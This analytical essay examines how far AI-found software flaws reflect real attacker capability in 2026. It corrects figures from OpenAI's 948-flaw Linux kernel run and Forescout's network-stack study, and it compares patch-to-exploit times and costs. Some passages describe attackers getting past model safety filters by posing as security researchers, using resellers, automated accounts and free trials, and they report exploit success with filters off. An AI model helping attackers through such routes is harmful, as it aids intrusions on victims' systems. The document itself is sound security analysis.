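The best-documented case of attackers finding a bug with AI appears in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). The criminals' zero-day exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool.

SiliconANGLE (2026) called this the first confirmed case of its kind. Google is more careful, saying it has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. It does not think the model was its own Gemini. The evidence it describes comes from the script, which has textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and a severity score that the model apparently made up.

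Those features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google adds that language models are well suited to finding this kind of flaw. A developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's own security check, and a model can spot such a contradiction by reading the code.

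The exploit works only for someone who already has a valid username and password, so the criminals would have needed stolen credentials. It is unclear whether they ever used it successfully. Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this, while SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them. The case shows that criminals had a working zero-day exploit, probably made with AI's help, but not that they profited from it.

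### What the announcer has and the attacker lacks

Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos Preview months before most people could use anything comparable. Anthropic monitored its selected partners for misuse but did not block their requests. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

Wider availability does not necessarily give an attacker the same abilities. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, with safeguards on Fable 5 that can pass some requests to a weaker model. ExploitGym tested models with the providers' safety filters off. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to none. The filters blocked 88% of the attempts before the agent had used any tools, and the rest never got beyond studying the target.

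That test used the ordinary prompt, and a determined attacker would try others. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers tell Gemini that they are security experts doing research. One such group was looking for flaws in home routers. Attackers also get around account limits by buying access through resellers, creating accounts automatically and abusing free trials. Google's report does not say how often the models complied. ExploitGym's result of zero is probably too low for a skilled attacker, but its result of 120 depends on access that most attackers would not have.

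Attackers need source code less than they used to. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 patched flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source Microsoft does not publish. They gave the models the compiled files from before and after each patch, a reconstruction of the source and Microsoft's public descriptions. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, while Opus 4.8, the best of the other models tested, wrote none. But anyone can get a copy of Windows to practise on, whereas an expensive firewall or an industrial controller is harder to obtain.

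The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. An established criminal group could easily afford that, and so could some individuals. Anthropic's budget matters more in open-ended searches, where the company can pay for thousands of runs that find nothing.

The law affects researchers and attackers differently. Anthropic's researchers tested closed-source products offline and followed the rules of the makers' bug bounty programmes. An attacker can also practise offline, but breaking into a victim's system is illegal and may leave evidence. The law also bars researchers from trying their exploits on strangers' computers, so an attacker willing to take the risk can learn things about real targets that a developer cannot.

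### Starting from a patch

One of the attacker's two large advantages over the announcer is that a single working exploit may be enough. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 21 Windows flaws, or 38%, with up to three attempts at each. If every new flaw offered the same chance, an attacker who tried five would have a 91% chance of exploiting at least one.

The other is that the attacker can skip the first step by starting from an N-day. When a company releases a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions to work out where the flaw was. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take skilled people a long time. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers needed a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws.

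Mythos Preview was much faster. Given 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, it wrote its first exploit in under an hour and had written eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before they reach users, and the median gap for these 18 was 19 days. On Windows, Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically takes a week to offer a patch to 90% of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

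Xiao and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The researchers used a restricted model, prepared the test machines and analysis files beforehand, and switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, and the Windows ones need an existing foothold on the machine. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

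Still, most of the tools they used are standard, and starting from a patch fits how attackers already work. For 77% of the newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list, the first evidence of exploitation came after the flaw was public. Google has seen APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. An attacker who works this way may never find a new bug, so counts of AI-discovered vulnerabilities would not include the resulting attacks.

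## Two announcements corrected step by step

In November 2026 two organisations announced flaws they had found with AI and gave enough numbers for outsiders to apply these corrections. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how an unreleased model found, exploited and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Forescout, a company that secures connected devices, searched ten pieces of network software with generally available Claude models. OpenAI spent $1.2 million running its model, and Forescout spent at most $2,300.

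### From 5,034 targets to 948 Linux flaws

ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives the size of the search as 5,034 targets, containing about 2.8 million lines of kernel code. The agents reported 2,308 candidates. If each candidate belongs to a single target, at least 2,726 targets (54%) yielded no candidates.

Agents reproduced 1,724 of the candidates, so precision is at least 75%. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls the other 584 false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that the model's analysis was wrong in only 3% of those 584. The other 97% may include real flaws that the agents could not trigger in a virtual machine, for instance because they need particular hardware. If all of them were real, precision would be about 99%.

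OpenAI's agents judged that 1,238 of the reproduced flaws could give root access, and they wrote working exploits for 1,169 of those, or 94%. Mythos Preview exploited only 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym, even with the defences off. OpenAI's agents worked with a normal distribution's defences on, but their 94% excludes the flaws they thought useless for gaining root, whereas ExploitGym counted every flaw. They exploited 68% of all 1,724 reproduced flaws.

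The 1,169 exploits trace back to 948 flaws, so 221 of them repeated a flaw that another exploit already used. The earlier totals presumably contain duplicates too, so dividing 948 by 2,308 would not give a meaningful success rate. Recall is unknown because nobody knows how many such flaws the kernel contains.

Of the 200 early exploits, 20 (10%) used a flaw other than the assigned one. A maintainer who patched only the assigned flaw would have left the exploited one open. A working exploit therefore doesn't prove that the accompanying bug report is right.

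### What the $1.2 million bought

OpenAI's bill of $1,213,430 comes to about $1,280 per distinct flaw. That includes the cost of writing patches, which an attacker would skip. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the figure a ceiling because it expects better tools to lower it.

But the bill covers only the API credits for using the model, not the work of building the system or the researchers' review of every exploit, patch and severity rating. At the $50 to $500 per report that Pesoli and colleagues assume, reviewing 948 flaws would add between $47,000 and $474,000. An attacker could avoid most of this expense.

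The average cost is a better guide to what an attacker would spend here than it was for the OpenBSD bug, because that search produced only one bug that serious. OpenAI spent $241 per target. If the 948 flaws were in 948 different targets, each target had a 19% chance of yielding a root exploit. An attacker who used the same system to search 20 random targets would have a 98% chance of getting at least one, for about $4,800. If the flaws came in pairs, so that only 474 targets contained any, the chance would still be 86%.

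OpenAI also compares the cost with contest prizes. Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a Linux exploit of this kind and TyphoonPWN $70,000, so OpenAI values its 948 exploits at $18.9 million to $66.3 million. No contest would buy that many at those prices. Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays for attacks on a hardened version of Linux, has accepted 26 zero-day exploits of this kind in 2026.

OpenAI's test on an adapted kernelCTF system produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The extra hardening therefore raised the cost per exploit by less than a quarter, at least for the first 21.

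### The model's share and the scaffold's share

The number of Linux exploits from OpenAI has grown quickly. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported 24 exploits that give root access. A July run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 for $513,690, and the October run produced 948.

The unreleased model found nearly six times as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much in October, so the number of flaws per dollar rose only 2.4 times. If OpenAI also improved the scaffold between the runs, part of that gain came from the scaffold. On the other hand, developers had been hardening the kernel for three months, which should have made the October search more difficult.

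The July run is better evidence of what attackers could do this year, because outsiders such as Semgrep have also had access to GPT-5.6 Sol. The run cost about $3,100 per exploit. But OpenAI's team had its own scaffold and presumably worked without the safety filters, which stopped every GPT-5.5 attempt on ExploitGym.

The novelty claim may also concern the older model. According to Help Net Security, a sample of 166 exploits contained ten techniques that were new to OpenAI's researchers and to outside specialists. ENTER.CO reports that five were "data-only" attacks, which alter data the kernel relies on without redirecting its code. July's run produced 166 exploits, so the sample may be that entire run. Either way, new techniques go beyond what Carlini and colleagues reported for Mythos Preview, which combined known ones.

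Linux suits a system like this because its source code is public, a virtual machine costs little, and the system can confirm that a root exploit works by checking whether it gained root access. The run is therefore weaker evidence of what the system could do against software that an attacker can't copy and test.

### Flaws that other people were already fixing

By the end of OpenAI's ten-day scan and manual analysis, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for another 43. A further 299 were under public discussion, which brings the total to 403, or 43% of the flaws. Infobae reports that the maintainers were making progress on their own and that OpenAI sent its reports after the run, so other people's searches probably found most of these 403.

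These 403 flaws are still evidence of what the model can do, provided its agents couldn't read the public discussions. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI's system finds flaws others cannot. They also suggest that a secret stock of Linux exploits would lose value quickly, since people outside OpenAI seem to have known about two in five of these flaws within days.

OpenAI's patches are proposals that maintainers still have to evaluate, although TechRadar's headline describes the flaws as "found and patched". In its wider open-source programme, OpenAI counts 1,885 issues across 65 projects, with 661 patches produced and 458 (69%) accepted. At that rate, the kernel's maintainers would merge about 650 of the 948 patches. They may be stricter than most, and they have a long queue. TechSpot (2026) reports that each kernel release now fixes nearly 2,000 CVEs, up from about 500.

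Maintainers disagree about AI contributions in general. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* quotes Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saying that AI fixes drove much of a recent kernel update. The maintainer of one part of the kernel told him that AI-written fixes there now outnumber AI bug reports. But Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that Lorenzo Stoakes, an experienced reviewer, gave up several of his duties over poor AI submissions, which he said made up about half of what he saw. Neither Torvalds nor Stoakes was commenting on OpenAI's run.

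An attacker who wanted to repeat the run would lack OpenAI's model and scaffold, and would still need an account on each victim's machine. That reduces the danger, but attackers do use exploits of this kind. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists one such vulnerability, Copy Fail from spring 2026, as actively exploited.

### Ten network stacks for about $2,000

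Forescout's targets were TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Industrial controllers, medical devices and network equipment contain them, often for years after anyone last updated the code. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes a three-stage method. Code scanners flagged suspicious patterns, Claude agents judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit them, and the system then tried to run the software and trigger the flaw.

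The models were available to anyone, but the scanners also used 32 rules that drew on years of specialist work. Forescout's researchers had created the rules from the records of their earlier investigations, then reviewed and refined them. One kind of rule looks for buffer overflows. Researchers could also guide the final stage.

The search produced 362 initial findings, or 312 after removing duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312 as flaws, a precision of 32%. Of those 99, 66 were new and 33 were already known. Forescout reported 54 of the new flaws to developers because it believed they still affected the latest versions. The other 12 may only matter on old devices, though many of those are still in use.

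Forescout compared the results with 82 known flaws in the stacks. The system found 33 of them, a recall of 40%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be from about 30% to 51%. It is probably lower for unfamiliar kinds of flaws, because Forescout had examined seven of the ten stacks before and wrote the rules from that sort of experience. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the known flaws.

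Recall was highest for memory errors in code that handles network traffic. Logic and design flaws, such as predictable values that should be random, were harder to detect. The rules may explain part of that gap, since it is easier to write a pattern for copying too much data than one for a mistaken assumption.

The model cost $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. These figures leave out validation, which took about 80 hours, compared with about 10 for the automated analysis. If people did all the validation at $100 to $250 an hour, it cost $8,000 to $20,000, several times as much as the model. The labour cost may be lower, because some of the 80 hours may have been machine time.

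| | OpenAI, Linux kernel | Forescout, ten network stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | 312 after removing duplicates |
| Precision | At least 75%, checked by agents | 32%, after testing and review |
| Recall | Unknown | 40% of 82 known flaws |
| Model cost per flaw | $1,280 | $12 to $23, or $18 to $35 per new flaw |
| Estimated cost with checking | $1,330 to $1,780 | $93 to $225, or $139 to $338 per new flaw |
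| What each flaw comes with | A working root exploit | Confirmation that the flaw is real |

Forescout appears to have spent far less per flaw than OpenAI, but OpenAI's spending also covered exploits and patches. Neither estimate includes the cost of building the system. Forescout's researchers also had to refine the agents' instructions and prepare environments in which the software would run.

Forescout compares its 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in Project Memoria, its earlier investigation of 14 stacks. The AI system was clearly faster, but the comparison overstates its advantage because the two projects covered different sets of stacks and the 90 hours exclude the time needed to build the system.

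Special access may also have helped the researchers. Forescout has described a scheme, the CVP, that gives verified defenders a model with adjusted safeguards. If the researchers used it for this study, an attacker with an ordinary account might get more refusals than they did.

The choice of targets makes the model look worse but makes the study more relevant to attackers. Some of the software came only in compiled form, and automated inspection of it cost about six times as much and took about twice as long as inspecting source code. Reconstructing the program can also introduce errors, which lead to more false alarms. But one of the devices was a discontinued wireless access point whose manufacturer had ceased operating. The system found seven flaws specific to that device, including an administrator login that the owner cannot change. Nobody will patch these flaws, so an attacker who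 finds them can use them for as long as the device stays in service.

### A state team, a skilled individual and a beginner

A state team could probably come closest to OpenAI's result. It can afford $1.2 million, and it has people who can build a scaffold, judge an exploit and get the initial account on a victim's machine. It lacks OpenAI's unreleased model, so the 948 flaws do not predict what it could find today, but it could use other models such as GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3 recently helped people find more than 1,000 critical flaws in the kernel and other open-source projects.

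The Forescout study probably understates what such a team could do. The sixfold cost of working on compiled code hardly matters when the whole model bill is about $2,000, and a state has good reason to look for flaws in industrial equipment that will never get a patch. The team would still have to turn those flaws into attacks, and Forescout's figures do not cover that work.

Forescout's budget is realistic for a skilled individual. The expertise behind the rules would be harder to match, but one person can manage with less on a smaller target. Hacktron's *Why Mythos doesn't matter (for us)* describes how a researcher at the company asked Claude Code to look for ways around the login check in oauth2-proxy, a program that controls access to websites, and left it to work while he slept. He later pointed it to existing research on unusual proxy configurations. The work turned up two zero-days.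 Model use cost about $200, and the work took one or two days of a professional's time.

At Pesoli and colleagues' rates, those days would be worth $800 to $4,000, so here too labour cost several times as much as the model. An individual who does the work personally doesn't have to pay for the labour but still needs the skill. A beginner would have been unlikely to give the researcher's hint about proxies.

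Neither November announcement describes a test with a beginner, but Forescout has made a claim about beginners on other evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that Forescout tested 50 models in an earlier study. The company concluded that the best, including Opus 4.6, can find and exploit flaws without complex prompts, putting this within reach of inexperienced attackers. The researchers also found four zero-days in OpenNDS, software that manages logins to public Wi-Fi, including one in code their team had already analysed by hand.

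They used single prompts, RAPTOR (an open-source scaffold for security work) and their own extensions to it. A beginner could download RAPTOR, but the extensions and the ability to tell a real flaw from a false one are harder to get. In the network stacks, 213 of the 312 candidates were not confirmed, and someone without that ability would have spent most of their time on flaws that might not exist.

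A beginner would therefore do better with code in which a crash is enough to confirm a flaw, or with a known flaw that already has a public exploit. OpenAI warns that defenders should treat a low-privileged account on an outdated system as equivalent to root access for a "well-resourced threat actor". An attacker needs far fewer resources once someone has published an exploit for a flaw in that system.

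### Rediscovery with the same model

When two teams separately find the same flaw, that is evidence that finding it didn't depend on one team's people or private scaffold. In August 2026, for example, Calif and the cloud-security company Wiz separately found the same flaws in PHP, the language WordPress is written in. The evidence is stronger the more the two searches differed.

Suppose a reader thinks a flaw is equally likely to be easy or hard to find. Any competent team has a 50% chance of finding it if it is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard. After one team announces the flaw, a second team with different tools looks at the same code and also finds it. The second team's success is ten times as likely if the flaw is easy, so the reader should now be 91% confident that it is.

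Now suppose the second team uses the same model with similar prompts. It will tend to repeat the first team's success even if the flaw is hard for everyone else. If it has a 90% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 60% chance of finding a hard one, a second find raises the reader's confidence that the flaw is easy only from 50% to 60%.

The assumption that shared models lead to shared finds is reasonable. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that a single model tends to examine code the same way each time, and that different models each find a different share of the bugs in the same target. People also copy one another. According to VulnCheck (2026), within a month of Copy Fail becoming public on 29 April, researchers disclosed several more Linux flaws with similar paths to root, many of them found with AI assistance. Those researchers presumably learned where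 to look from the first disclosure.

Some apparent rediscoveries involve no search. Techzine reports that the discoverer of Dirty Frag, one of those later flaws, had to publish early because a third party had worked out the problem from a fix that maintainers had quietly made. That is evidence of skill at reading patches, but little evidence of skill at finding bugs from scratch.

Correlated finds can still be useful evidence for a defender. In the shared-model example, a third team using that model would also have at least a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and so would an attacker with similar prompts. Rediscovery with a shared public model is therefore good evidence that other users of that model can find the flaw, even though it is weak evidence that the flaw is easy to find in general.

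Shared methods also distort estimates of how many flaws remain. Forescout's system found 99 flaws, including 33 of the 82 that people already knew about. If it was equally likely to find every flaw, the ten stacks contain about

99 × 82 / 33 = 246 flaws.

Subtracting the 82 known flaws and the 66 new ones leaves 98 that nobody has found. But the rules came from earlier investigations, so the system was probably better at finding flaws like the known ones. The true number is therefore likely higher.

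Readers also need to know about the flaws that only one team found. If two teams each find 50 flaws in a program and share two, an announcement about those two would make it seem that everyone is finding the same flaws, although 96% of each team's finds were its own.

### What an announcement has to report

Readers could correct most announcements in this way if developers published these facts:

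- **The whole search.** How many targets did the team search, how many times did it run the model on each, and why did it stop? The count should include targets that yielded nothing and earlier runs that the team abandoned.
- **Every stage of sorting.** This means the number of candidates before and after removing duplicates, and how many the team checked, rejected or left unchecked. If it checked only some, it should say how it chose them.
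- **The meaning of "confirmed".** An agent's reproduction, a crash, a working exploit and a maintainer's agreement are different kinds of evidence. For exploits, readers also need to know which defences were on.
- **Human work.** Hours matter more than a statement that experts were involved, and the total should cover preparing the test machines, writing rules and prompts, steering the model and checking its results. The prompts and messages can follow once a fix is out.
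- **Total cost.** It should include failed runs and state separately what the team spent on building the scaffold, checking results and writing patches.
- **The model and its safeguards.** The team should give the exact version, who else can use it and whether safety filters were on.
- **A comparison run.** Running the same model in a scaffold that anyone can download, and an older model in the team's own scaffold, would help readers separate the two contributions.
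- **Recall on known flaws.** Forescout's 33 out of 82 is a useful figure. It would be better still if the flaws had become public after the model's training ended and nobody had used them to write the rules.
- **What an attacker would need first.** An account on the machine, an unusual setting or access to a private network can turn a critical flaw into a minor one.
- **Overlap and later results.** The team should say how many flaws other people had already found, then publish the maintainers' verdicts and the number of fixes some months later.

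The original announcement can include most of this, because the numbers are already in the scaffold's logs and the team's invoices. Maintainers take longer to give their verdicts, and the count of fixes for the 948 Linux flaws only runs to the end of OpenAI's ten-day analysis.
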